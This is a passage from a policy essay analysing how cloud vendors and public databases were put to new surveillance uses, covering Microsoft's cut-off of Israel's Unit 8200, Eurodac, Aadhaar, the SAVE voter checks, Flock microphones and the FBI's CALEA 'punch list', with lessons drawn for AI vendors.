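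Part of the August allegation had been published in February, when the Associated Press reported that the army used Azure to compile information from mass surveillance, including transcribed and translated phone calls, and that several Azure subscriptions belonged to Unit 8200. The first review therefore came after a published claim of mass surveillance and still found no breach of the terms. The Guardian added the type of file, the country where the data was stored and the history of the project, and Microsoft called the new allegations "additional and precise". The first review also looked mainly for harm to people, and a reviewer doing that could easily overlook a large storage bill. In May, Microsoft described its terms as banning uses that inflict harm or affect people in ways the law prohibits, and in August it said they banned mass surveillance of civilians.

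### Why business records reveal so little

Smith's two guiding principles, both about privacy, were that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and does not open its customers' files in this kind of investigation. Covington and the technical consultants therefore worked from financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and never looked at the ministry's content.

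Such records can show how many terabytes a customer stores, in which country, and how much translation it buys, but not whose voices are on the recordings. The invoice would look the same if an army filled that space with drone video or old payroll files. Whether surveillance is targeted or mass depends on whom the files concern and why the agency chose them, and Microsoft's rule kept the company from checking either. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company "could not access" under its privacy commitments.

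There are good reasons for the rule. Hospitals, newspapers and opposition parties also keep files in the cloud, and they would be worse off if a vendor opened a customer's archive whenever someone made a serious accusation. Governments would also press the vendor to open archives for them. Microsoft can hardly promise privacy to every customer and then make exceptions for those it distrusts. If the data were classified, the vendor's staff might also break the customer's law by looking at it.

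Under this rule, a vendor can still ask customers to explain how they use its services. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, which left the explanation to the party that knew the answer. Microsoft could have asked the same question in 2022, when its engineers were in daily contact with the unit. A vendor can also treat a combination of facts as a reason to ask. If a signals intelligence agency wants a segregated area, enormous storage for audio and large amounts of translation, the vendor can infer a good deal without seeing any files.

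The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* criticises the 2026 summary for not examining the contents of the data and not mentioning staff departures at Microsoft Israel. The second omission seems more serious. Microsoft had explained why it did not read the data, but it could investigate what its own employees knew, and the summary does not say whether anyone in Israel had withheld information.

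Microsoft is not the only vendor with a limited view of what its customers do. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, an army department told Amazon in early 2024 that it was uploading the photographs to use Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, for facial recognition. The Guardian reported this in November 2026, based on leaked documents and military sources. An Amazon spokesperson replied that the company has no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud. That may be true of the photographs themselves, but if the report is right, the customer had told Amazon why it was uploading them.

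### What a million calls an hour does to errors

Greater scale also multiplies mistakes. Suppose that software reads a transcript of every call and flags those that sound dangerous, and that it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless calls, which would be very good for such a task. At the reported aim of a million calls an hour:

1,000,000 calls × 24 hours = 24,000,000 calls a day

24,000,000 × 0.001 = 24,000 false alerts a day

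If an analyst needs five minutes to dismiss each false alert, dismissing them all takes 2,000 hours a day, or the full working day of 250 analysts. If one call in 100,000 concerns a planned attack and the software catches all of them, 240 of the more than 24,000 daily alerts are true, so about 99% of the people it flags on a given day have done nothing to justify it.

With the same software and error rate, the older system would have produced far fewer false alerts. If the unit followed 30,000 suspects who each made eight calls a day, it would process 240,000 calls and get 240 false alerts, which three analysts could clear. The extra storage multiplies the false alerts by a hundred. An agency that can't hire 250 more analysts will be tempted to act on alerts that nobody has checked.

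The target of a million calls an hour comes from the reporting, but the error rate and the other inputs are assumptions. No one has published the accuracy of the unit's tools or shown that it screens every call in this way. The unit did have a system called "noisy message", which gave a danger rating to each text message it collected. The Associated Press reported that the army cross-checks transcribed and translated intelligence with its in-house AI systems for targeting airstrikes, where a false alert could be fatal.

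A better filter would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't help people the army uses the archive against in other ways. An intelligence officer who had served in the West Bank told +972 Magazine that when the army needs to arrest someone and lacks a good enough reason, the archive "is where they find the excuse". That search starts with a person and goes back through their calls, so it works without a filter. It also works better the more calls the unit keeps, since almost anyone will have said something incriminating over enough hours of talk.

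### Where the data went

The archive survived Microsoft's decision. SiliconANGLE (2025) cites a Guardian report, published on the day of the announcement, that Unit 8200 planned to move some of its call databases to Amazon Web Services. Microsoft's summary also mentions the plan but does not name Amazon. The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services* reports that, according to Israeli military officials, the unit had backed up its data before it lost access.

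The departure may itself have involved an ordinary request, for higher data transfer quotas. Internal Microsoft screenshots supplied by whistleblowers are said to show that the company helped Israeli officials arrange a bulk transfer out of Europe by raising the limits on how much data they could move at once. The transfer allegedly began on 7 August, a day after The Guardian's article and eight days before Microsoft announced its second review. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025) reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties sent the screenshots to Ireland's data protection regulator. Al-Monitor's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025) names another group, Eko, as the complainant. The regulator was still assessing the complaint in December 2025.

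Leaving the transfer quota unchanged could have kept much of the data in Europe while lawyers and regulators worked out what to do. Moving 11,500 terabytes would take about 106 days at 10 gigabits a second, but under 11 days at 100 gigabits a second. The actual quotas are not public, and the unit needed to move only its own share of the data.

Microsoft replied that customers own their data, that the transfer was this customer's choice and that it "in no way impeded" the investigation. The transfer probably didn't impede the investigation, since the investigators were never going to look at the data. But it could have impeded a European regulator with the power to demand the files, which is the complainants' main concern. Blocking the transfer would also have put Microsoft in a difficult position, because a cloud company that stops customers from leaving with their own files will soon lose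 most of its customers.

### What a refusal still achieves

An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the cut-off had done "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the army from moving the work to one of the army's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Hossam Nasr, an organiser of the employee protests, called the decision unprecedented but said it affected a small subset of services for one unit. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) called it a first step and asked Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities.

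However, officials have a reason to play down a loss. *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, an opinion article from the Israel Democracy Institute, claimed that the decision had already affected signals intelligence, but the article argues for less dependence on foreign companies and may overstate the damage. Both sides may be partly right. The unit kept its recordings but lost the tools and environment that engineers had spent years fitting to them, and a new supplier would have to redo at least some of that work. Nobody has published the cost or the length of any interruption.

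A refusal also puts pressure on the next vendor. After reading why these recordings left Microsoft, Amazon can't plausibly treat a request to host them as a routine migration. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, said that Microsoft's conduct should be a wake-up call to other suppliers. There is little sign so far that they have treated it as one. The digital rights group EFF wrote to Google and Amazon with similar concerns, and neither gave a substantive reply.

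Yotam Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, sees a larger role for vendors in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (2025). He argues that courts tend to defer to security agencies and that the agencies' internal checks are weak, especially after a failure like that of 7 October 2023, so a company that supplies the infrastructure may be the only outsider able to stop a programme. He also warns that agencies may respond by avoiding private clouds, particularly foreign ones. There are hints of this in Israel, whose AI chief, Erez Askal, warned in November 2026 against relying on foreign AI companies and called for independent data centres. If the army kept an archive on its own servers, no outside engineers could leak documents about it and no vendor could switch it off.

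That is a real drawback of refusing, though mainly when the refusal comes late. By September 2025 the unit had spent more than three years building its archive and had time to copy it. If Microsoft had asked in 2021 what the audio was and declined to host it, the unit might have bought its own servers, as one of its members thought it should, but it would have had to start from the calls of tens of thousands of people. Microsoft now says it is strengthening its checks on national security customers before signing contracts.

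## How biometric databases and camera networks took on new purposes

Microsoft's reviewers had to work out from invoices and emails what Unit 8200 was doing in Azure. A change of purpose is often easier to trace in a government database, because a law or official notice states what the database is for and anyone can compare that statement with the next version. This section covers Eurodac, the European Union's fingerprint database for asylum seekers; Aadhaar, India's identity number; SAVE, the American system for checking immigration status; and the street cameras and microphones that Flock Safety sells to American police.

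### Eurodac: from asylum claims to police searches

The Dublin Convention of 1990 set rules for which European country must examine each asylum application. To apply them, a country needs to know whether an applicant has already applied elsewhere. The European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2725/2000* (2000) created the Eurodac fingerprint database for this purpose and allowed no other use of the data. Countries had to take the fingerprints of every applicant aged 14 or over and send them to Eurodac with the person's sex and a reference number, but no name.

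Proposals for police access came up within a few years. The EU's data protection watchdog, the European Data Protection Supervisor (2010), traced the idea to the Hague Programme, a 2004 plan for justice and home affairs, and to a 2005 paper in which the European Commission listed the lack of access as a shortcoming. Ministers took up the idea in June 2007, and the Commission proposed a law in September 2009. The supervisor found the proposed conditions strict and well drafted, but had "serious doubts" that the law itself was legitimate. EU countries had just agreed to let each other search their police fingerprint databases, and the Commission had not waited to see whether that was enough.

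The Commission tried again in 2012. Peter Hustinx, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, objected to using the fingerprints "just because the data has already been collected". His office's *EURODAC* (2012) also pointed out that it is unfair that police can use Eurodac to identify an asylum seeker from a fingerprint found at a crime scene, when no similar database covers everyone else.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013* (2013) gave police access to the Eurodac fingerprint database anyway, and *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024) expanded the database again.

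| | 2000 law | 2013 law | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Deciding which country handles an asylum claim | The same, plus fighting terrorism and serious crime | Ten, including immigration control and support for the EU's visa systems |
| Minimum age | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| What a record contains | Fingerprints, sex, reference number | Much the same | Also a facial image, name, nationality, date of birth and a scan of a passport or other document |
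| When police may search | Never | After other databases have failed to identify the person | After checking other databases, even if they produced a match |
| What police may search with | Nothing | Fingerprints | Fingerprints, a face, a name or document details |
| Records of recognised refugees | Blocked | Open to police for three years | Open to police until the record expires |
| Fingerprints of people found staying illegally | Compared, then erased | Compared, then erased | Kept for five years |

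Lawmakers gave reasons for each change. They said that police sometimes have a suspect's name but no fingerprint, and that a suspect may use several identities, so a match in one database doesn't settle who he is. They presented the lower age limit as a way to protect children and trace missing ones. When police find that a record belongs to a child, they may use it for law enforcement, "in particular" against child trafficking, but this wording doesn't limit them to trafficking cases.

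Some safeguards remained after both rounds. Police may search only as part of a specific investigation into terrorism or another serious crime, and the law forbids routine comparison of whole lists. A separate authority must approve each search, though it may belong to the same organisation as the officers who ask, and in urgent cases it can check afterwards.

The lawmakers' description of police access also changed. In 2013 they called it "a change of the original purpose" of Eurodac. In 2024 they repeated most of that passage but called it "a further development to the original purpose". By Koops's test, the 2013 law wasn't function creep, because the legislature openly debated the change and called it one. The 2024 wording comes closer. The starting point for judging such changes also shifted. Peers (2024), a law professor at Royal Holloway, University of London, summarised the earlier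 purposes as support for the Dublin system "with some law enforcement access". Compared with that summary, police access becomes simpler, but compared with the 2000 law, the system has gone from one purpose to ten.

Police have rarely used their access. In 2025 national forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, ran 1,103 searches, less than 0.1% of the system's traffic, according to eu-LISA's *Eurodac annual statistics 2025*. eu-LISA's *Eurodac 2025 annual statistics factsheet* (2026) reports 7.1 million records in the database. The strict conditions may have kept the number of searches down, or police may never have needed the access much, as Hustinx suspected when he asked the Commission for evidence.

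The next few years should help distinguish these explanations, because the old conditions no longer apply. The first phase of the new Eurodac began on 12 June 2026, according to eu-LISA (2026), the agency that runs it. Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability* reports that, despite faults on the first day, the system can now process faces and exchange data with other EU border systems through a common search portal and a shared store of identities. If police searches rise sharply under the easier rules, the old conditions were probably what kept them low.

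### Aadhaar: a welfare number that banks and phone companies wanted

Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that the Indian state assigns to people after collecting their biometric data and photographs, according to GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade body. The full title of its governing law, the Aadhaar (Targeted Delivery of Financial and Other Subsidies, Benefits and Services) Act, gives its purpose. The number lets an office confirm that the person claiming a subsidy is the person entitled to it.

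Parliament passed that law only in 2016. Companies had been collecting people's data since 2009 without any legislation, according to Global Voices' *Despite proven flaws, India's biometric ID scheme was upheld* (2018). Before 2016, no statute defined the number's purpose, and the new law allowed uses far beyond welfare. Section 57 let companies and private individuals use Aadhaar to establish someone's identity, and mobile companies, banks and schools asked for it, according to ThePrint. The authorities also required people to link the number to their phones and bank accounts.

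The government's main assurance was that private use of Aadhaar was voluntary. Its lawyers called Section 57 "only an enabling provision" that let people use Aadhaar to prove their identity if they wished. That assurance is a weak safeguard if someone can't get a phone connection without an Aadhaar number.

In the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) and another versus Union of India and others* (2018), decided on 26 September 2018, four of the five judges upheld the scheme but narrowed it:

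| Use of Aadhaar | After the ruling |
|---|---|
| Welfare payments and subsidies | Allowed, but nobody may lose a benefit for lack of an Aadhaar card |
| Income tax | Still compulsory |
| Compulsory links to phone numbers, bank accounts and school admissions | Struck down |
| Demands by private companies under Section 57 | Struck down |
| Disclosure for national security under Section 33(2) | Struck down as written |

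LiveLaw's *Sections 33(2),47 & 57 Of Aadhaar Act Struck Down* (2018) reported on the day of the ruling that both sections had been struck down. IndiaSpend's *Host of private companies, organisations shut out of Aadhaar* reported that the government can still obtain data for national security, but only if a judicial officer, such as a sitting High Court judge, approves. Justice Chandrachud dissented, arguing that Aadhaar violated privacy and that private use would lead to data being exploited.

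Lawyers and companies soon disagreed about how much private use the ruling had ended. Conventus Law (2018) reported that the court had barred private entities from using the number to establish identity under a contract. iSPIRT, an Indian software industry group, argued in *Why the SC ruling on ‘Private Players’ use of Aadhaar doesn’t say* that voluntary use had survived, and quoted the court's remark that there "may not be a problem" if someone chooses to offer the card. The group had an interest in that reading, but Parliament moved the same way in 2019, when it amended the law to let banks and phone companies accept Aadhaar from customers who volunteer it. The ruling therefore ended compulsion more firmly than it ended private use, and the court didn't punish the companies that had collected data before 2016.

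The most serious allegation concerns Aadhaar's original purpose. In a tweet reproduced by Global Voices, Anjali Bhardwaj said that an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand starved to death after losing her food ration because her ration card was not linked to Aadhaar. If she was right, a reviewer who looked only for new uses of the number would have missed the worst harm.

### SAVE: from one applicant to a whole electoral roll

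State and federal agencies used SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) to check, one person at a time, whether foreign-born people were eligible for certain government benefits, according to OPB's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs SAVE, says it is for checking status before an agency grants benefits or licences, "as well as for other lawful purposes".

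The request to change SAVE came from the president. On 25 March 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order on elections that told DHS to give state and local officials free access to systems for checking voters' citizenship. DHS made an agreement with the Social Security Administration on 15 May and launched the new version on 22 May, 58 days after the order. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) identifies three changes:

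| | Before May 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in it | Mostly immigrants and naturalised citizens | Also citizens by birth |
| What it searches | Immigration records at three departments | Also the Social Security master file |
| How someone searches | One person at a time, using an immigration number | A spreadsheet of many people, using Social Security numbers |

The two changes to searching reinforced each other. Suppose a county has 900,000 registered voters and a clerk needs two minutes to check each one. Checking everyone would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 clerks for a year, so under the old system no county would try. The attempt would also have failed, because most people born in the United States have no immigration number to enter. After May 2025, a clerk could upload the list as a file.

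The searches also gave DHS new data. When a state had only the last four digits of voters' Social Security numbers and uploaded those, the Social Security Administration sent DHS the full number for every voter it could match.

Congress had tried to prevent this kind of system. In the 1960s, officials proposed a national data centre that would combine many agencies' files and probably identify people by Social Security number. The public outcry led to the Privacy Act of 1974, which requires agencies to announce a new use of their records at least 30 days in advance and invite comments. The government published eight such notices for SAVE and its predecessors between 2001 and 2020, but none before the 2025 launch. It issued them in late October and November, after the League of Women Voters and others had sued, and made the changes effective before anyone could comment.

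DHS officials knew about the problem. Internal privacy assessments from July and September 2025 described the new system as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act and warned that gaps in the Social Security data could produce false results. People who become citizens don't have to tell the Social Security Administration until they need a new card or claim a benefit, so its records can still list them as foreigners.

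SAVE flagged more than 25,000 names on state voter lists as possible non-citizens and found more than 330,000 dead people still registered, according to a document that The Washington Times (2026) reviewed. Removing dead people from the lists is a sensible use of a bulk check. But in Travis County, Texas, a quarter of the voters SAVE flagged as possible non-citizens had already proved their citizenship. If that rate held nationally, which nobody has shown, about 6,000 of the people flagged would be citizens with proof on file, and others could be citizens without it. Officials wrote to the people flagged, and some eligible voters who didn't reply lost their registration.

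Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the new system on 22 June 2026, ruling that it violated the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act and that the agencies had acted arbitrarily. The older SAVE remains in place, according to The Texas Tribune. The government appealed and asked to keep using the new version in the meantime. Sooknanan refused on 8 July, and an appeals court had also refused by early September, according to EPIC's *Appeals court rejects Trump administration effort to reinstate SAVE voter purge database* (2026). The appeals court found only that the government had not made a strong enough case to restore the system while the appeal continues, so EPIC, a privacy group and one of the plaintiffs, overstates the decision when it says the court "upheld" the ruling.

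In November 2025, before the plaintiffs won, Sooknanan declined to suspend the system because they couldn't yet show irreparable injury. States then ran their voter lists through it, and some of the League's members lost their registrations. Those cancellations helped give the plaintiffs standing, the legal right to sue.

### Flock Safety: microphones that were to listen for screams

No legislature chose what Flock Safety's products would do. The company is best known for cameras that read licence plates, but police can now also search its footage by typing a plain description. Unlike IBM's video search, this doesn't rely on fixed tags. Flock also sells microphones that listen for gunshots and alert the police.

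In October 2025 the digital rights group EFF warned that Flock was about to add "Distress Detection" to these microphones, so that they would pick up the voices of people in trouble. Flock first advertised that the feature would detect "screaming", then changed the word to "distress" after EFF wrote about it. This account comes from *Matthew Guariglia's Techdirt Profile*, which reprints articles he wrote for EFF, so it gives the view of the feature's main opponents.

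EFF objected that the feature could send armed police to any loud argument in the street, that it threatened civil liberties, and that listening to people's voices in public would be illegal under some states' eavesdropping laws. A gunshot detector mostly avoids the legal problem, since a gunshot isn't a conversation. The feature would have used the microphones already in the street and changed only the sounds they reported.

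Flock ended the pilot in July 2026, saying it had removed the feature "after careful consideration and community consultation". Flock does not say who first wanted the feature in the sentence Guariglia quotes, but Guariglia describes it as a product that Flock offered to its customers. New York's police likewise said that vendors had brought them the search by skin tone. A vendor that has sold a city a network of microphones has its own reason to find more uses for them, so a review triggered only by customer requests would miss some of these changes.

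The pressure on Flock went well beyond one campaign group. Intercept reporter Sam Biddle said in the outlet's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) that "the entire political spectrum hates" the company's cameras. Local politicians control the budgets that pay for Flock, and some cities had turned against their contracts, so the company had commercial reasons to give way. It kept the microphones, which still detect what Flock markets as "community disruption", including fireworks and street races.

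### The steps that recur

Set side by side, the cases share four steps, though no system took all of them in the same way.

| Step | Eurodac | Aadhaar | SAVE | Flock microphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something already exists for one purpose | Asylum seekers' fingerprints | Biometric records for welfare | Immigration records, and Social Security records | Microphones for gunshots |
| New users gain access | Police and Europol | Banks, phone companies, schools | Election officials in any state, free of charge | None, since police already used them |
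| It takes less to start a search | A match elsewhere no longer rules out a search | A company can ask a customer for the number | A whole list at once, without immigration numbers | A raised voice instead of a gunshot |
| A link to other data | A shared store of identities | Phone numbers and bank accounts | The Social Security master file | None reported |

The third row mixes two kinds of threshold. Eurodac's rules set a legal threshold, the grounds an officer must give, and lawmakers lowered it in a published text. SAVE had a practical threshold. The clerk's time limited searches, though no rule had set that limit, and DHS removed it by adding an upload button. Practical thresholds are easier to lose because nobody wrote them down as safeguards, and a request to remove one looks like a request for a better tool. Storage was also a practical threshold at Unit 8200.

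Linking a database to other data can also be enough to lower the threshold for searching it. Under the 2024 Eurodac law, officers normally have to check their own country's databases and those of other countries before searching Eurodac. They can skip those checks if a query to the EU's shared store of identities shows that Eurodac holds the person's data. The store is meant to connect the EU's systems, but it also gives officers quicker access to a database of people who are not suspected of a crime.

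The records show that earlier steps make later ones easier to justify, as Hustinx warned in 2012. The 2024 lawmakers no longer had to defend police access to Eurodac itself and mainly had to explain why it should be simpler. But one step does not inevitably lead to the next. Police have had access to Eurodac for over a decade and, as far as the 2025 figures show, have not used it for mass searches, which the law still forbids.

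### Who reversed the changes

Three of the four systems lost some or all of their new functions, two of them in court. India's Supreme Court cut back Aadhaar about two years after the 2016 act, and Parliament later restored some private use. In the United States, a district judge undid the SAVE overhaul after 13 months, though an appeal could still restore it. Flock withdrew its own feature nine months after EFF's warning. Nobody has reversed the changes to Eurodac, and the legislature that made them later extended them.

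The courts could act on SAVE because they could compare the 2025 version with the official notice from 2020, and Judge Sooknanan listed the differences. Flock's microphones had no such document, so the decision about them depended on what the company thought its customers and their voters would tolerate. Flock dropped the feature after about nine months, roughly as long as the SAVE lawsuit took, but it could restore it without asking anyone.

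Openness was not enough to preserve the limits on Eurodac. The EU published its proposals, an official watchdog objected in detail, and the legislature voted. This openness probably helped to produce the strict conditions of 2013, but the EU relaxed them in 2024.

### Where the comparison with AI products holds

The changes to these systems cover all four parts of a product's possible uses. Giving police access to Eurodac changed what its operator permits. The Social Security link changed which data SAVE could read, and the spreadsheet upload changed how much it could process. Distress Detection would have added an ability. Customers ask language model vendors for all four kinds of change.

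Aadhaar is the closest parallel to general-purpose AI. Almost every organisation sometimes needs to know who a person is, so an identity number is useful far beyond welfare, just as a model that can summarise letters is useful far beyond one ministry. The Supreme Court asked who was demanding the number and whether people could refuse, rather than listing every proper use. A vendor could ask the same questions about a deployment.

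The first problem with the comparison is that a general model usually has no purpose on record. This difference is smaller than it looks, since DHS's phrase "other lawful purposes" is nearly as open as the Pentagon's "any lawful use", and Aadhaar ran for seven years without a statute. But the Privacy Act required DHS to describe SAVE's records, users and sources in each notice, and AI vendors have no equivalent duty to publish what each customer's version can access.

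The people affected are also harder to find. Members of the League of Women Voters could point to a cancelled voter registration and trace it to a named system, but someone an analyst picks out with a language model's help may never learn that a model was involved, and so would have nothing to take to court.

Changes to AI models can also be harder to undo than changes to databases. If a court strikes down a modified database, its operator can return to the earlier version. A vendor can withdraw a feature from a model it hosts, but it can't recall a model that customers have downloaded or one it has installed in a closed environment like the Pentagon's. A change to a vendor's standard product also reaches every customer who buys it, including some with worse intentions than the customer who requested the change, whereas a change to SAVE affected one system.

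A vendor could create the missing record by writing down the purpose of each deployment, as DHS does. Every agency that uses SAVE signs an agreement stating what it will use the system for. Those agreements bind the agencies, but they did not stop DHS from changing the system itself. A vendor that records only its customers' promises would have the same gap, because those promises don't describe the product the vendor will be supplying two years later.

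## How interception functions were built into telephone networks

In the 1990s, American telephone companies received requests like those AI vendors receive now, but the FBI made its requests publicly, as a list of nine functions. Phone companies, privacy groups, a regulator and a court then argued over the list, so anyone can follow what happened to each function.

### How a lawful tap works

In lawful interception, an authority uses its legal powers to tap communications through functions built into the network. In most countries, an investigator first gets a warrant from a court and takes it to the suspect's phone company.

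Judge Tatel (2000), in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, describes two kinds of surveillance order in American law, and much of the later argument depended on the difference between them. To listen to conversations, the police need a wiretap warrant. A judge must find probable cause to believe that someone is involved in a crime on a specified list, and must also find that ordinary investigation has failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. To learn only which numbers someone dials, the police need a pen register order, for which an officer need only certify that the information is likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation.

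When a tapped phone makes or receives a call, software in the switch, the computer that connects one phone line to another, copies the speech and sends it down another line to the police. The American system can deliver speech on one channel and data about the call, such as the number dialled, on another, so police with only a pen register order can receive the data without the conversation.

The log should show whether anyone is misusing the function. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007), an article on a Greek case described below, describes this check in equipment from Ericsson, a Swedish manufacturer. The phone company's staff enter each warrant in a management program, which keeps a list of the taps requested. The switch keeps its own list of running taps. A tap that appears only in the switch's list probably has no warrant.

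This design suits targeted surveillance because the switch copies the calls of a named subscriber. Unit 8200, by contrast, stored the calls of millions of people in Azure.

### The 1994 Act and the FBI's nine requests

New telephone services made tapping harder. The FBI gave Congress 183 examples of technology that kept investigators from fully carrying out an authorised tap or number trace. Mobile networks could handle only a limited number of taps at once, and features such as call forwarding sent calls away from the line the police were monitoring.

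Congress responded in October 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). The Act requires carriers, the companies that run telephone networks, to be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them. Carriers must also be able to supply "call-identifying information", which the Act defines as dialling or signalling information that identifies the "origin, direction, destination, or termination" of a communication. They must be able to deliver both to a place away from their premises and protect communications that the interception order doesn't cover.

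Congress wanted to preserve existing police powers without enlarging them. The House committee promised in its report that law enforcement would have "no more and no less access to information" than before. The Act also bars the police from dictating the design of equipment, so the industry writes a technical standard, and a carrier that follows it is safe from fines of up to $10,000 a day. Anyone who thinks the standard is deficient can petition the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, which must consider cost and privacy before it changes anything.

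The industry's standard, J-STD-025, appeared in December 1997 after two years of proceedings and negotiations with the FBI. Privacy groups petitioned the FCC, arguing that the standard gave the police too much because it included data sent in packets, as on the internet, and the location of the antenna tower a mobile phone used at the start and end of a call. The Justice Department and the FBI also petitioned, asking for nine more functions, which became known as the "punch list", a builder's term for unfinished jobs.

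The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (1999) granted six of the nine requested functions. The table's revenue column shows what five manufacturers expected to earn by selling each function to carriers. The FCC used these estimates as a guide to cost.

| Function | What the police would receive | Expected revenue | 1999 | By 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference calls | The conversation of the other parties while the suspect has them on hold | $37m | Adopted | Required |
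| Party messages | Notice of who joins, leaves or goes on hold | $64m | Adopted | Struck down in 2000, then restored |
| Feature keys | Notice that the suspect has used call waiting, forwarding and similar services | $35m | Adopted | Struck down in 2000, then restored |
| Network signals | Notice of ringing, busy tones and message alerts | $57m | Adopted | Struck down in 2000, then restored |
| Timing | Time stamps that match call data to speech | $20m | Adopted | Required |
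| Dialled digits | Every digit the suspect presses after a call connects | $121m | Adopted | Struck down in 2000, then restored with an off switch |
| Tap status | Confirmation that the tap still works | $37m | Refused | Not required |
| Continuity tone | A signal that the line to the police still works | $3m | Refused | Not required |
| Service changes | Notice that the suspect has added or dropped a service or changed number | $40m | Refused | Not required |

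The FCC also granted some requests only in part. The police could hear the other parties to a conference call while the suspect had them on hold, but not after the suspect hung up. The FBI wanted call data within three seconds in 99% of cases, but the FCC accepted the industry's offer of eight seconds in 95%.

The FCC refused to require three functions that would have given the police information about the state of a tap or the suspect's subscription. It read the Act as requiring carriers to be able to intercept calls, not to prove continually that a tap works, and privacy had little to do with these refusals. It added that carriers could still supply the functions voluntarily or for payment.

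Dialled digits were the most expensive and intrusive item. When a suspect calls a long-distance company's toll-free number and then keys in the number he really wants, his own carrier has already connected the call and has no reason to listen for further tones, so a pen register would show only the toll-free number. The function makes the carrier keep a tone decoder on the line and send the police every digit. But people also key in bank account numbers, voicemail passwords and prescription numbers, and the equipment can't separate these from telephone numbers. The FCC admitted it was concerned about giving such digits to police who had only a pen register order, but required the function anyway.

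### What the court sent back

Carriers, industry associations and privacy groups challenged four of the six functions, along with the requirements on tower locations and packet data. On 15 August 2000 the appeals court in Washington struck down the four and told the FCC to reconsider them.

Tatel found that the FCC had never explained why the functions fell within the Act. It had used "origin" for the number of an incoming call, for the tone that announces a waiting call, and for a person's return from hold. The industry standard defined all four words in the Act's definition as telephone numbers. The FCC could depart from the standard only where the standard was deficient, and it had not said what was wrong with those definitions.

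The FCC had also failed to justify the expense. It had called the cost of each function "not so exorbitant as to require automatic exclusion". The judges asked its lawyer whether the cost would have been too high if the punch list had added 90% to the price of the standard, and he replied, "I suppose it is a line-drawing exercise." The Act required the FCC to protect privacy, and the lawyer conceded that, for dialled digits, it had handled the question with "a little bit of hand wringing and worrying".

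Tatel overstated the added cost at issue when he wrote that the punch list added more than 45% to the cost of the standard. That figure compares $414 million with $916 million, and the $414 million includes the three functions the FCC had refused. The six it adopted came to $334 million, or about 36%, and the four before the court came to $277 million, or 30%. His objection doesn't depend on the percentage, because the FCC had offered no way to tell what percentage would be too high.

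The court upheld the other two disputed items, tower locations and packet data. The FCC had explained why tower locations fell within the Act, accepted that a pen register order wasn't enough to obtain them, and refused a New York police request to pinpoint phones by combining signals from several towers. Packet data was a harder question because each packet contains an address and a piece of the message, and under the standard the police could receive both. The court upheld this item because the FCC's order didn't require carriers to hand over content without legal authority.

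### The regulator restores all four

The judges had ruled only that the FCC had not justified the four functions, not that the functions were illegal. In April 2002, the FCC's *Order on Remand* (2002) restored all four and gave carriers until 30 June, 80 days after its release, to provide the six adopted functions. This time the FCC wrote its own definitions of the disputed words, and they covered more than telephone numbers.

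Its cost analysis relied heavily on FBI funding. The Bureau and the Justice Department had agreed to pay manufacturers for the software upgrades on more than 90% of switches. Even if customers had to pay the manufacturers' full estimate for the four functions, the one-off charge would be about $1.45 per mobile subscriber and $1.20 per household with a landline.

The FCC left the courts to decide which kind of order the police need to obtain dialled digits, and required carriers to be able to switch off the function that extracts the digits. It rejected a proposal that the police decode the tones themselves, partly because they would then receive the whole conversation.

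By then much of the work was done. The industry had added the new functions to its standard in May 2000, three months before the court struck down four of them. By April 2001, although those four were not legally required at the time, four manufacturers had included all six functions in the software for six major switches. Carriers could turn off each function separately on five of these switches, but couldn't turn off the party messages on the sixth.

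The mobile phone companies' association had warned that the FBI's payments might lead carriers to adopt every function before anyone had settled whether the functions were lawful. The FCC instead counted the bundling in the functions' favour, reasoning that because one upgrade contained all six, leaving some out might not save carriers any money. A vendor that builds a feature while its lawyers are still discussing it can expect its own product team to make the same argument.

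### What the public list achieved

The FBI ended up with the six functions that the FCC had granted in 1999. The successful lawsuit delayed the deadline by nine months, secured a rule that carriers must be able to turn off dialled digits, and forced the FCC to give better reasons. Anyone who cites the punch list as a model of public control should acknowledge that these gains were modest.

Still, the list helped opponents because each item had a name, a purpose and a price. A phone company could object that a function cost too much, and a privacy group could point out that dialled digits include bank account numbers. Outsiders couldn't make such specific objections to the Pentagon's proposed "minimal refusal rates" for OpenAI's models, because the phrase doesn't identify which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove.

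The list also narrowed the debate, as an itemised list of additions can do when people have already accepted the larger product. The FCC examined only the functions that somebody had formally disputed and refused to reopen the rest of the standard. The privacy groups EPIC, EFF and the ACLU objected that this shielded the industry's work from public scrutiny. Manufacturers expected to earn $916 million from the core standard, more than twice as much as from the whole punch list.

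### Broadband and internet calls

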